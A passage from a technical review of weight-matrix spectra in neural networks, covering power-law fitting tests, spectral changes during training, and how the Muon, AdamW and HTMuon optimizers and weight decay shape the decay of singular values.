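The two-parameter alternatives also have an advantage, because a power law can at best match their fit. The truncated power law becomes an ordinary one when θ is very large, so it can never fit worse. A log-normal density is a parabola on logarithmic axes, and a wide enough parabola is nearly straight, so the log-normal can approximate a power law as closely as needed.

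### Image classifiers

Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with all four alternative distributions in 32 layers of pretrained image classifiers. A pure power law fitted best in 22 layers and a truncated one in the other 10. The fitted α ranged from 1.95 to 3.57, apart from two layers of the Inception network at 4.48 and 5.26. All ten truncated cases had an α of 2.18 or less, which the finite size of the matrices could explain. A power law with a low α falls slowly and predicts larger eigenvalues than the matrix has, so adding a cut-off improves the fit.

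They also fitted 82 layers of language models built for tasks such as parsing and finding names in text, and saw similar heavy tails, but their table of best-fitting curves covers only the image classifiers.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow reached a different conclusion in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*. They ran the goodness-of-fit test on the dense layers of VGG19 and AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and rejected the power law if p fell below 0.05 or if a truncated power law fitted significantly better.

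| Layer | α in both papers | Best fit, Martin and Mahoney | Goodness-of-fit p | Thamm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, dense 1 | 2.29 | Power law | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, dense 2 | 2.25 | Power law | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, dense 3 | 3.02 | Power law | 0.999 | Kept |
| VGG19, dense 1 | 2.27 | Power law | 0.0011 | Rejected |
| VGG19, dense 2 | 2.19 | Power law | 0.0007 | Rejected |
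| VGG19, dense 3 | 2.07 | Truncated | 0.059 | Rejected for truncated |

Martin and Mahoney's fitted exponents agree with those of Thamm and colleagues to two decimal places, but the two groups disagree about whether the spectra follow a power law. Martin and Mahoney looked for the best of five curves, which can still fit badly. In AlexNet's first two layers, Thamm and colleagues could not distinguish the pure power law from the truncated one (p = 0.36 and 0.21), but the pure power law failed the goodness-of-fit test.

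They also tested two smaller networks they had trained themselves, and rejected the power law in one layer but did not reject it in the other (p = 0.96). In total, two of the eight layers passed. Those two have 1,000 and 300 eigenvalues, while four of the six that failed have 4,096, which fits the warning that small samples pass easily.

Thamm and colleagues' Hill plots show that a single exponent can fail to describe the whole tail. In VGG19's last dense layer, α was about 2 for intermediate eigenvalues and about 3 for the largest. They concluded that the fitted exponent is a "heuristic tool" for comparing spectra and not a genuine property of the tail.

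Both tests also assume independent eigenvalues, but Thamm and colleagues found that the singular values of trained layers are still as evenly spaced as those of a random matrix. By the formula they used, the number of values in an interval expected to contain 20 has a standard deviation of only about 1, compared with about 4.5 for independent draws. If the tail is equally regular, a true power-law spectrum would lie closer to its fitted curve than the synthetic data do and would get a p-value near 1, as AlexNet's third dense layer did. The test would then be too lenient, so a rejection would be stronger evidence against a power law than its p-value suggests, and a pass would be weaker evidence for one.

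### Tests on transformers

He, Jiang and colleagues (2025, *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*) trained three English-to-Chinese translation models with 9.6 to 19.2 million parameters and compared power-law and exponential fits for whole query, key and value matrices. The power law fit consistently better in all three models only for the value matrix in the first layer of the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence). For others, it fit better only at particular points in training.

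He and colleagues acknowledge that a log-normal often fitted better than the power law, including for this value matrix after the first epoch of training. They kept the power law partly because earlier work had found that it described most weight matrices well. The result supports a heavy tail in one matrix, but not specifically a power law.

They also counted a spectrum as heavy-tailed when its KS distance from the fitted power law was below 2/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. This limit is very loose. The 64-value exponential from the earlier worked example would pass, because its KS distance is 0.16 and the limit for 64 values is 0.25.

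*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* reports the broadest tests on language models. It applies likelihood-ratio tests, at the 5% level, to each weight matrix of several pretrained models. Each cell below gives the number of matrices for which the power law fitted better, the number for which the rival distribution fitted better, and the number for which the test was inconclusive.

| Rival | GPT-2 small (49 matrices) | GPT-2 large (145) | Pythia-1B (64) |
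|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7 / 3 / 39 | 14 / 0 / 131 | 5 / 0 / 59 |
| Log-normal | 0 / 3 / 46 | 0 / 0 / 145 | 0 / 0 / 64 |
| Truncated power law | 0 / 7 / 42 | 0 / 18 / 127 | 0 / 2 / 62 |
| Stretched exponential | 1 / 3 / 45 | 0 / 3 / 142 | 1 / 0 / 63 |

Across the three models, the power law fit significantly better than the exponential in 26 of 258 matrices and significantly worse in 3, leaving 89% undecided. Chance alone would produce about 13 significant results in 258 tests, so there is some sign of heavy tails, but not in most individual matrices. The power law never beat the log-normal or truncated forms, as expected, since it could hardly do better than tie with them.

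The alternative distributions did somewhat better in the two image models. The truncated power law was the better fit in 9 of 50 matrices in a vision transformer and in 14 of 37 in ResNet34, a convolutional network.

The matrix counts equal four per block, plus one more for each GPT-2 model, so the query, key and value matrices seem to have been tested as one joined array.

The same authors got much clearer results from small networks. They trained 100 copies of a six-layer network with ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) to recognize handwritten digits, and pooled the eigenvalues of each layer across the copies. This gave 51,200 values for each of the first five layers and 1,000 for the last. In the first five layers, the power law fit better than the exponential, with normalized ratios of 6.8 to 8.2. In all six layers, it fit worse than the log-normal, truncated and stretched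 forms, with ratios between −3.2 and −9.1 and p-values of 0.002 or less. In the last layer, it also fit worse than the exponential.

These layers show that fitting better than an exponential is only weak evidence for a power law, but pooling exaggerates the evidence against the power law. If the 100 networks have nearly the same spectrum, pooling them repeats one curve 100 times, and the normalized ratio grows about tenfold. A pooled ratio of −5 then corresponds to about −0.5 for one network, which is inconclusive, like most of the language-model results.

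Pooling can also create a cut-off. At α = 4.2, close to the average fit for most of these layers, taking 100 times as many independent draws from a power law should make the largest eigenvalue about four times larger. Pooling 100 nearly identical spectra adds no such larger values, so the pooled spectrum would look truncated even if each one followed a power law perfectly.

### How many values a test needs

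For an exact power law, the largest of n eigenvalues is n^(1/(α−1)) times the smallest. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* reports an average fitted α of 3.87 for GPT-2 small and 4.01 for GPT-2 large. At α = 4, the 64 eigenvalues of a GPT-2 small head would span a factor of 4, the 768 of an MLP matrix a factor of 9, and the 4,096 of a matrix in a larger model a factor of 16. The singular values would span only the square roots of these factors, so a head's would fall by half from first to last, and many curves look alike over such a short range.

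Applying the likelihood-ratio test against an exponential density to made-up spectra with no noise shows the effect:

| Spectrum | Values | Normalized ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 2 | 64 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Power law, α = 4 | 64 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| Exponential decay with rank, from the worked example | 64 | −1.6 | 0.11 |
| Power law, α = 4 | 384 | 2.4 | 0.02 |

Even if an attention head's spectrum followed a power law with α = 4 exactly, the test would not favor the power law over an exponential. It would just barely do so for a power-law tail covering the top half of the spectrum of a GPT-2 small matrix. The inconclusive results for whole matrices therefore suggest that the fitted tails were short, that the spectra bend away from a power law, or both.

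None of these studies applied either test to the QK or OV matrix of a single head. Only Thamm and colleagues ran the full goodness-of-fit simulation, and they ran it on image classifiers. The published tests on transformers are the likelihood ratios for whole stored matrices.

### A power law as a summary

A defender of the power law can reply that it need not be exact. Alstott and colleagues argue that whether data "really" follow a power law is often the wrong question, because real data are noisy and any ideal curve will fail a goodness-of-fit test if there are enough data. They find it more useful to compare the power law with other distributions. Since more flexible curves can always be found, they say researchers should consider only curves that some plausible process could produce.

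This reply works well for weight matrices in one respect. Clauset and colleagues warn that curves that look the same over the observed range can give very different predictions beyond it, for example about rare, severe earthquakes. But we can compute every singular value of a weight matrix, so there is usually nothing beyond the observed range to predict. Over a stated range of ranks, a slope and a measure of misfit describe the curve compactly, even if a log-normal would fit slightly better.

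Several findings about trained spectra don't depend on the exact curve. Outliers beyond the random baseline remain outliers even if the tail is log-normal. Energy shares, participation ratios, and the similarity between layers come directly from the singular values. Fitted exponents can still rank matrices of the same shape by steepness if the researcher uses the same estimator and range of ranks for each.

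Claims that depend on the far tail are harder to defend. Martin and Mahoney use the fitted exponent to assign nearly all of their layers to one class of heavy-tailed random matrices, whose defining properties hold for infinitely large matrices. Thamm and colleagues consider it unclear whether trained matrices belong to such a class. If the eigenvalues follow a truncated power law or a log-normal, their mean and variance are always finite, so the critical values α = 2 and α = 3 are no longer special.

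The argument that a spectrum has no natural scale also weakens. A truncated power law has a scale θ, beyond which large eigenvalues quickly become rare, and the slope of a log-normal on logarithmic axes changes steadily with eigenvalue size. Either curve can be smooth, with no visible break between signal and noise, so a smooth plot is not evidence that the matrix looks the same at every scale.

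## How the spectrum forms during training and depends on the optimizer

The weight matrices of a trained model show only the final spectrum. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show when the spectrum formed. Experiments that change the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, show whether a model could have performed as well with a different spectrum.

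### Spectra over the course of training

For Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), the company's researchers examined five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens and has a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. The spectra of different matrices developed on different schedules:

- MLP spectra took on a power-law-like shape by the first checkpoint, after less than 1% of training, and changed little afterwards.
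- Attention output matrices stayed close to the random baseline from start to finish.
- In some blocks, the joined query-key-value array grew large outliers, and these kept developing late in training. Which blocks did this varied with model size.

The researchers judged these shapes from plots, as they had for GPT-2. They suggested that the MLP spectra form early because the model first has to match the basic statistics of its training text, and the loss falls fastest during that stage. They did not know why the output matrices barely changed. Those matrices might be undertrained, or a random-looking spectrum might work well for them.

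The singular directions settled much later than the MLP spectra. For each of a matrix's top 30 directions, the researchers listed the 20 closest vocabulary tokens and counted how many matched the finished model's lists. Matches became common only near the end of training. This test is strict, since a small rotation can change a list of tokens, but the researchers also read some of the early directions and found them uninterpretable long after the weights had reached their final distribution. An MLP matrix can therefore have nearly its final spectrum before training has determined most of what it will compute.

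*Diffract* studied longer training, using a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 20, 100, 200 and 400 billion tokens and released OLMo 2 models trained on 4 to 6 trillion. It decomposed each attention head's query, key, value and output slices separately. After 20 billion tokens, the head spectra had a random bulk with the beginnings of a power-law tail. From 100 billion tokens on, they had outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law describes. The released models with 7 and 13 billion parameters had similarly complex spectra.

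The runs of different lengths were separate models, each with its own full learning-rate schedule, rather than snapshots of a single run. The 200- and 400-billion-token runs reused a sample of 100 billion tokens, so repeated data could explain some of the change between 100 and 400 billion tokens. This is less of a concern because the released models trained on far more text and had equally complex spectra.

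The MLP matrices kept a power-law tail throughout, and it was already there after 20 billion tokens. This agrees with Conjecture's finding, since Pythia's first checkpoint comes after only about 2 billion tokens. But the power law fitted less well, by KS distance, as training went on and the models improved.

*Diffract* concludes that a power-law tail is "necessary but not sufficient" for better performance. The model trained on 20 billion tokens already had the tail but performed worst in the series, which supports "not sufficient". The better models did not fit a power law more closely, and in the MLP matrices the fit got worse. The evidence for "necessary" is much weaker. Every model in the study had the tail, but all of them were trained with AdamW on the same recipe. Anything that happens early in all such runs would look necessary, including side effects of the optimizer. Testing necessity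 would require a model that performs well without the tail.

### New data, same spectrum

The same team then trained the finished models further on specialized data such as mathematics. The spectra barely changed, although the models became much better at math problems. To check that the small changes in the spectra didn't matter, the team combined the singular directions of the math-trained model with the singular values of the original one:

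W = U_math Σ_original V_mathᵀ.

The hybrid scored as well as the math-trained model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, so the model's learning about mathematics was in the directions. The learning rate in this stage started at a tenth of its earlier peak and fell to zero, so the spectrum could change only a little. The result may not hold for training at higher learning rates.

The singular directions that changed most during the extra training were those in the narrow peaks of the spectrum. The team saw this as a sign that adaptation happens there, but a simpler explanation may be that the directions rotated within each peak. A peak is a cluster of nearly equal singular values, and the directions in such a cluster rotate easily, as they do in a flat head spectrum. Comparing the subspace that each whole peak spans before and after the extra training would separate real change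 from this rotation.

A second experiment kept all the directions and shuffled the singular values among them. Shuffling the whole spectrum reduced the model's quality almost to zero, even though the rank plot stayed the same. Shuffling only the bulk values did little harm. A model thus depends on which directions have the large singular values, and much less on how the bulk values are distributed among the rest.

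The quality of a head's power-law fit was also a poor predictor of its importance. The team reverted heads one after another to their state before the math training and tracked the loss of accuracy. Ordering the heads by KS distance was barely better than ordering them at random.

### Muon's update

Most language models have been trained with Adam or AdamW, a variant that shrinks the weights in a separate step. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so all weights move by similar amounts. It rescales each entry separately, without using the structure of the matrix. In the simplest version, which uses only the sign of each entry, a gradient whose entries are all positive becomes a matrix of ones, which has a single nonzero singular value.

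Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the gradient as a matrix. Each step works as follows:

1. Add the new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones, called the momentum.
2. Decompose the momentum as B = UΣVᵀ.
3. Replace every nonzero singular value with 1, which gives O = UVᵀ.
4. Subtract ηO from the weights, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose the momentum is the 2×2 matrix from the first section, with rows (3, −4) and (8, 6) and singular values 10 and 5. Ordinary gradient descent would change the weights twice as much along the first singular direction as along the second. Muon instead updates the weights with the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which has the same singular directions but both singular values equal to 1.

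Computing a full decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates step 3 by repeatedly applying a polynomial, such as p(x) = 3x − 3.2x³ + 1.2x⁵. The matrix version needs only multiplications and acts on each singular value separately. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.30, then 0.81, 1.15 and 1.00. A value of 0.001 roughly triples each time and reaches only about 0.24 after five rounds, so the smallest singular values of a badly unbalanced matrix stay below 1.

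Muon's updates have nearly equal singular values, but the weights they add up to may not. A direction that appears with the same sign in every step grows by the learning rate η each time, while one whose sign keeps changing cancels out. If the directions of each step were random and independent, the sum would approach the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. Muon only limits the change in each singular value of the weights to about η per step.

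### Muon and Adam compared

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a GPT-style model with 160 million parameters using Muon and Adam. Across ten random starts, the value, output and MLP down-projection matrices had much flatter spectra with Muon than with Adam from the beginning of training, as measured by spectral entropy, effective rank, the energy in the top ten directions and the spread between the quartiles. Adam's spectra fluctuated during training and depended heavily on the random start.

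They also applied Muon to some matrices and Adam to the others. The table gives the validation loss (lower is better) after 10,000 steps.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Ungated MLP | Gated MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 3.852 |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 3.687 |
| Value, output and MLP | 3.586 | 3.531 |
| All attention and MLP matrices | 3.565 | 3.513 |

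Muon also made the query and key spectra flatter, but using it on those matrices improved the loss by only 0.02 to 0.03. Nearly all the gain came from using it on the value, output and MLP matrices. If a flat weight spectrum lowered the loss by itself, using Muon on the query and key matrices should have helped more.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by what the matrices store. In their simplified model, a matrix holds separate facts, each linking one input direction to one output direction, and the singular values of the first gradient are close to the frequencies of the facts in the training data. Gradient descent therefore learns common facts much faster than rare ones, while Muon learns them at nearly the same rate. Adam can do either, depending on how the facts' directions line up with individual weights. They also ran a test with made-up biographies of more than 200,000 people,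 who appeared in the data with power-law frequencies. Both optimizers learned the common people well, but Muon learned the rare ones faster and more evenly.

Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, compared Muon and AdamW on a GPT-style model with 124 million parameters. (An AI system wrote all but one section of the paper, and the human authors checked it.) Muon's attention matrices had higher spectral entropy, computed from σ, at every checkpoint. The average difference was 0.38, which corresponds to an effective rank about 46% higher. For the attention input projection, they also report an effective rank of 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW, using a different formula, (Σσ)²/Σσ². A random 768 × 768 matrix would have an effective rank of about 550 by that formula, so Muon's spectrum was flatter than AdamW's but still far more concentrated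 than that of noise. Each optimizer was run only once, and both used the same learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other.

In a smaller experiment on Shakespeare's text, with three random starts, AdamW's stable rank collapsed but Muon's did not, and Muon reached a lower validation loss. On a small vision transformer trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, neither optimizer's stable rank collapsed, and AdamW did better. Beneventano and colleagues suggest that flat updates help when a task needs many directions and can be useless or harmful when it needs few. The two experiments show that flatter spectra don't always come with better performance, but they differ in data, task and architecture, so they don't show why.

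### Changing only part of each step

Muon raises the small singular values of the momentum relative to the large ones, and its success could come from the change to the small values or the change to the large ones. In *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) tested these separately by replacing with 1 only the singular values above a threshold τ (the top-targeted version) or only those below it (the bottom-targeted version). They trained a 12-layer, 768-dimensional language model on 0.8 billion tokens and recorded the validation loss.

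| Optimizer | Singular values of the momentum set to 1 | Loss | Effective rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | All | 3.280 | High |
| Bottom-targeted, τ = 0.003 | All but a few of the largest | 3.309 | High |
| AdamW with warm-up | None | 3.396 | Low |
| Bottom-targeted, τ = 0.001 | Those below τ | 3.409 | High |
| Top-targeted, τ = 0.0001 | About the largest 28% | 3.425 | Very low |
| Top-targeted, τ = 0.003 | About the largest 1% | 3.875 | Very low |

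All the momentum's singular values were far below 1, so setting them to 1 amplified them. Amplifying all but the largest few came within 0.03 of Muon's loss, although the amplified directions held only about 13% of the momentum's energy. Amplifying only the top directions did much worse, even when they held 96% of the energy. The directions with small singular values therefore carry useful information, but they contribute little to training at their original size.

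A flatter weight spectrum did not guarantee a lower loss. AdamW ended with a low effective rank and a loss of 3.396. The bottom-targeted version with τ = 0.001 kept an effective rank similar to Muon's but had a slightly higher loss than AdamW. Goyal and Ramkumar concluded that shrinking the largest directions of each step keeps the weight spectrum flat, but that this isn't what lowers the loss. Their experiments with a convolutional image classifier gave similar results. Equalizing only the largest singular values of each step produced much flatter weight spectra than ordinary gradient descent, but accuracy still fell towards that of gradient descent as the threshold rose.

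These runs were very short and ended before the equivalent of Pythia's first checkpoint. Spectra that are still forming may relate to loss differently from those of a fully trained model.

### HTMuon and the case for a heavier tail

In *HTMuon*, Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that Muon makes spectra too flat. They draw on HTSR, which links heavier tails to better models, and on the view that the smallest directions of the momentum are mostly noise. They found that a version of Muon with an exact decomposition did worse than the usual approximation, which leaves the smaller directions somewhat weaker. They also found that COSMOS, a variant of Muon, produced a heavier tail (a lower density exponent α) and better language models.

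Their optimizer raises each singular value of the momentum to a power p instead of setting it to 1:

O = U Σᵖ Vᵀ.

Setting p = 0 gives Muon, and p = 1 gives ordinary gradient descent with momentum. If the momentum's singular values follow a power law with rank exponent s, the step's singular values follow a power law with rank exponent sp, so α = 1 + 1/(2sp). Pang and colleagues mostly use p = 0.125, which is close to Muon. At that setting, a direction 1,000 times weaker than the strongest in the momentum is 42% as large as the strongest in the step.

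They trained LLaMA-style models on C4, a collection of web text, and measured perplexity.

| Parameters | Adam | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 32.21 | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million | 23.01 | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million | 17.11 | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |

HTMuon outperformed Muon at every model size, and its weight spectra had heavier tails. The improvement was about 3% to 4% for the two smaller models and 0.1% for the largest, though the paper also reports that faster versions of HTMuon beat Muon at 1 billion parameters. Muon's advantage over AdamW also shrank with size, from about 10% to under 1%. Pang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same trend.

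The experiment doesn't show that the weight spectrum caused the improvement, because changing p also changes how much each step follows weak directions. A slightly uneven step could reduce noise and, as a side effect, leave a heavier tail in the weights. HTMuon also doesn't contradict Goyal and Ramkumar's finding that small directions are useful, since it amplifies them almost as much as Muon does. Goyal and Ramkumar cite work in which choosing each step's singular values at random worked nearly as well as Muon's equal ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one particular decay is best.

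### Does a model need a particular decay?

Good computation doesn't require the steeper spectral decay that Adam produces. In the language-model studies that measured both optimizers, Muon's matrices had flatter spectra than Adam's, and Muon reached lower loss in every comparison. *Diffract* couldn't test this because all of its models used AdamW.

The result rules out one specific decay rate, but not weaker claims. The spectra of Muon-trained weight matrices are still far from flat, so language models may need some decay or a few strong directions. Pang and colleagues fitted density exponents to Muon-trained weights, but none of these comparisons ran the full statistical tests for a power law on them. The models compared were also small. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both much larger, were trained with Muon, so the optimizer works at that scale. However, these studies did not compare the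 spectra of such models with those of equally large models trained with AdamW.

A defender of HTSR could reply that Muon models would do even better with a heavier tail, as HTMuon's results suggest. That would make the tail helpful but not necessary. A simple "heavier is better" rule also fits the optimizers poorly, because Adam produces more concentrated spectra than Muon but performs worse.

### Weight decay

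Most training recipes use weight decay, which ordinarily multiplies every weight by the same factor, slightly below 1, at each step. This scales every singular value equally, so it leaves the rank exponent unchanged. Weight decay can still affect the spectrum's shape indirectly, because the gradient then rebuilds some directions and not others. The size of Pythia's MLP weights rose, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declined, which Conjecture's researchers suspected was due to weight decay. In Goyal and Ramkumar's much shorter runs, AdamW reached nearly the same loss with weight decay (3.396) and without it (3.397).

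Combined with Muon, weight decay puts a ceiling on the spectrum. Each step first multiplies the largest singular value σ₁ by (1 − ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay, and then adds at most η. So

new σ₁ ≤ (1 − ηλ)σ₁ + η.

When σ₁ is above 1/λ, the right-hand side is smaller than σ₁, so σ₁ shrinks towards 1/λ. If σ₁ is already below 1/λ, it stays below. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) proved this in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* and showed that, under certain conditions, Muon with weight decay solves the training problem subject to this limit on σ₁. In an image classifier trained with λ = 2, all singular values that started above the limit of 0.5 fell below it within about 400 steps. The limit also held in language models with 100 and 300 million parameters.

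The ceiling matters only when λ is large. At λ = 0.01 it would be 100, while the largest singular value of a newly initialized query matrix in GPT-2 small is about 1.1. Muon's flatter spectra in comparisons with AdamW therefore probably come from its update steps, not from the ceiling.

Spectral weight decay, which Andriianov and colleagues proposed, instead subtracts the same amount from every singular value. Subtracting 0.05 hardly affects a singular value of 1 but reduces one of 0.04 to zero. If a matrix has 1,024 singular values that follow σ_k = k^(−1/2), subtracting 0.05 from each removes every direction from rank 400 on, which gives the spectrum a cut-off it lacked. The top ten singular values' share of the energy rises from 39% to 66%.

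Subtracting a constant from the singular values is equivalent to adding λ times their sum to the training loss. When gradient descent on this combined objective reaches a minimum, slightly increasing the singular value of any surviving direction would reduce the original loss by exactly λ per unit of increase. Directions that would reduce it by less disappear. For exact minimizers, a larger λ never increases the sum of the singular values and never decreases the original training loss, so the method accepts a higher loss in exchange for a lower rank. Andriianov and colleagues trained a language model this way, and its useful computation fit within its effective rank, so a smooth tail extending to the last singular value isn't essential either.

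### Starting from a trained spectrum

If trained spectra look alike across models, a new model could start with that shape instead of reaching it through training. Readers proposed testing this in the comments on Conjecture's Pythia post. One wrote that a large speed-up would show that the shape matters and that standard initialization wastes effort. No change would suggest that the shape is a side effect of whatever training really does, and slower training would mean that the researchers had misunderstood something. The post's author expected a small early gain that would soon fade, because the weights reach roughly their final distribution early and most learning happens afterwards.

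The Pythia checkpoints support this expectation for the MLP matrices. Their spectra took shape within the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, so initializing the matrices with that shape could save at most about 0.7% of training, unless it also led the model to a better solution.

The initialization that Garbers and Oh tested, described earlier, did not lead to a better solution, which is closest to the "side effect" outcome. But they imposed an exponential decay, and a power law might behave differently. Final perplexity also doesn't show whether the first few thousand steps went faster. A more direct test would initialize a model with a trained model's singular values and random singular directions, then track the loss from the first step.

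Goyal and Ramkumar's language models instead began with output matrices of all zeros, following the setup of a public competition to train a small GPT as quickly as possible. Muon gave these matrices full rank in a single step, while AdamW was still increasing their rank when training ended. Adding a warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises gradually, raised the final rank of AdamW's weights and lowered its loss from 3.468 to 3.396. The same warm-up raised Muon's loss from 3.280 to 3.309.

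## Explanations of why trained spectra decay as they do

The choice of optimizer affects how steep a trained spectrum is, but it doesn't explain why the spectrum decays slowly. Theorists have attributed the decay to the training data, the function the network learns, noise during training, hidden structure in the matrices, and a critical point that good training approaches. These explanations can all be partly right, but each leads to at least one prediction that the others don't.

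### Power laws in the training data

Under Zipf's law, the kth most common word in a large body of text appears about 1/k as often as the most common one. Training on text could give a network's weights a similar power-law spectrum. Conjecture's researchers thought this likely because the covariance of tokens in the Pile also follows a power law, though with a different exponent. They also found power-law spectra in the covariance of GPT-2 small's residual stream, measured on about 10,000 sequences.

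Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, worked out how the shape could pass from words to gradients:

1. Token k appears with probability p_k ∝ k^(−a), where a is greater than 1.
2. Each token has an embedding vector v_k of length 1, and any two of these vectors are nearly perpendicular. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ p_k v_k v_kᵀ are then close to the probabilities themselves.
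3. A data matrix X holds the vectors of many tokens in a row. Its singular values are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, so they fall as k^(−a/2).
4. The gradient for the weights of a linear layer is XᵀG, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying by G can enlarge a singular value by at most the largest singular value of G, so the gradient's singular values are at most a constant times k^(−a/2).

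With a near 1, as for words, this gives a rank exponent s of about 0.5 and a density exponent α of about 2.

Step 2 is hard to satisfy because a model has far more tokens than dimensions. Suppose a = 1, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model has 768 dimensions, and the vectors of the rarer tokens point in random directions. Tokens beyond about rank 130 then make up half the text and spread their energy almost evenly across the dimensions. This would hide the power law after about the first hundred singular values.

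Step 4 limits a single gradient, but the weights are a sum of many, and the spectrum of a sum can be much flatter than the spectra of its terms. For example, two equally strong rank-one matrices with perpendicular directions add up to a matrix with two equal singular values. The derivation therefore makes inheritance plausible but does not establish it for weights.

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved a related result about activations. They considered Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues fall as j^(−a), with a above 1. A layer multiplies the inputs by a Gaussian random matrix and applies a polynomial of degree p to each neuron. Over almost the whole spectrum, the eigenvalues of the output covariance are then proportional to

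(log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^a,

up to constant factors. The exponent survives, apart from a logarithmic correction. That correction matters in practice. With a = 1.31, squaring or cubing the neurons gave fitted slopes between 1.06 and 1.17. In trained image classifiers, the slope moved the other way. The CIFAR-10 images had a slope of 1.35, and the last layer had 1.40 in a ResNet-20, 1.46 in a simpler convolutional network and 1.53 in an MLP.

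The random matrix in this theorem has a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, so power-law activations don't require power-law weights. The residual-stream spectra that Conjecture measured are therefore only weak evidence about where the weight spectra come from.

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) rejects "power-law in, power-law out", the idea that the decay comes from the data, as a full explanation. If the data were the only source, different architectures trained on the same data should end up with the same exponent, but the exponents of real models differ between architectures. Muon and Adam also give different spectra on the same data. A direct test of whether the decay comes partly from the data would train one architecture on artificial texts with different word-frequency exponents and check whether the weight spectra get steeper along with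 the text.

### A thresholded copy of the target

Another group of theories places the power law in the function to be learned instead of in the inputs. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs. The inputs are Gaussian, with no preferred directions. A "teacher" network of the same kind produces noisy labels, and a "student" network minimizes its squared error on them plus a weight decay penalty.

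The student's output depends on its weights W only through WᵀW, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W. Weight decay on W penalizes the sum of these eigenvalues, so it acts on them as spectral weight decay acts on singular values. The eigenvalues that the student learns are therefore

max(eigenvalue of (S* + δZ) − θ, 0),

where S* is the teacher's matrix and Z is a symmetric random matrix. The number δ measures the noise from bad labels and limited data, and θ is a threshold that depends on the strength of the weight decay.

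On its own, the noise would fill the interval from −2δ to 2δ. A target eigenvalue t larger than δ stands clear of this bulk, and the noise pushes it up slightly, to t + δ²/t. A smaller one is lost in the bulk. A surviving target eigenvalue therefore appears in the student's spectrum at

t + δ²/t − θ.

Suppose the target follows a power law, t_k = 10/k. With δ = 1 and θ = 1.5, the first eigenvalue becomes 10 + 0.1 − 1.5 = 8.6 and the fifth becomes 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1. The tenth equals δ, so it merges with the bulk, whose upper edge is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

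| Rank | Target | Weak decay (δ = 1, θ = 1.5) | Strong decay (δ = 1, θ = 2.5) | More data (δ = 0.25, θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.60 | 7.60 | 9.51 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.70 | 2.70 | 4.51 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.53 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | In the bulk | 0 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.5 | In the bulk | 0 | 0.13 |

Weak weight decay leaves nine outlier eigenvalues above a bulk of noise. Strong weight decay removes the bulk but keeps only four eigenvalues. With more data, 39 eigenvalues survive and the bulk disappears.

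The learned spectra are steeper than the target because subtracting a constant shrinks small eigenvalues by a larger fraction. Between ranks 1 and 4, the target has a slope of 1, while the learned spectra have average slopes of 1.3, 2.1 and 1.1. On a rank plot, a thresholded power law bends downward and ends in a sharp drop, much like the published curves for GPT-2.

Defilippis and colleagues link each part of the spectrum to a part of the error. The bulk is noise the student has memorized, the outliers are features it has learned, and targets still hidden in the bulk are features it has missed. With weak weight decay, a full heavy tail appears only when the number of examples is far above d^(2γ+1), where d is the number of inputs and t_k ∝ k^(−γ). For γ = 1 and d = 768, that means well over 450 million examples.

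The analysis assumes that γ is above 0.5. Since γ describes squared singular values, it equals 2s, so the theory covers only α below 3. GPT-2's average fitted exponents are above 3. The equations have been proved only for the case where the data and the dimensions grow in a fixed proportion. Defilippis and colleagues assumed that the equations hold more widely, and their simulations closely matched the predictions.

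### A solvable attention head

Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, obtained almost the same formula for attention. Their model has one head, uses the same matrix for queries and keys, and copies tokens without a value matrix. A target attention matrix generates the data. After training with weight decay, the learned query-key matrix is the target plus noise, with a threshold subtracted from each eigenvalue, negative results set to zero, and the rest multiplied by a constant.

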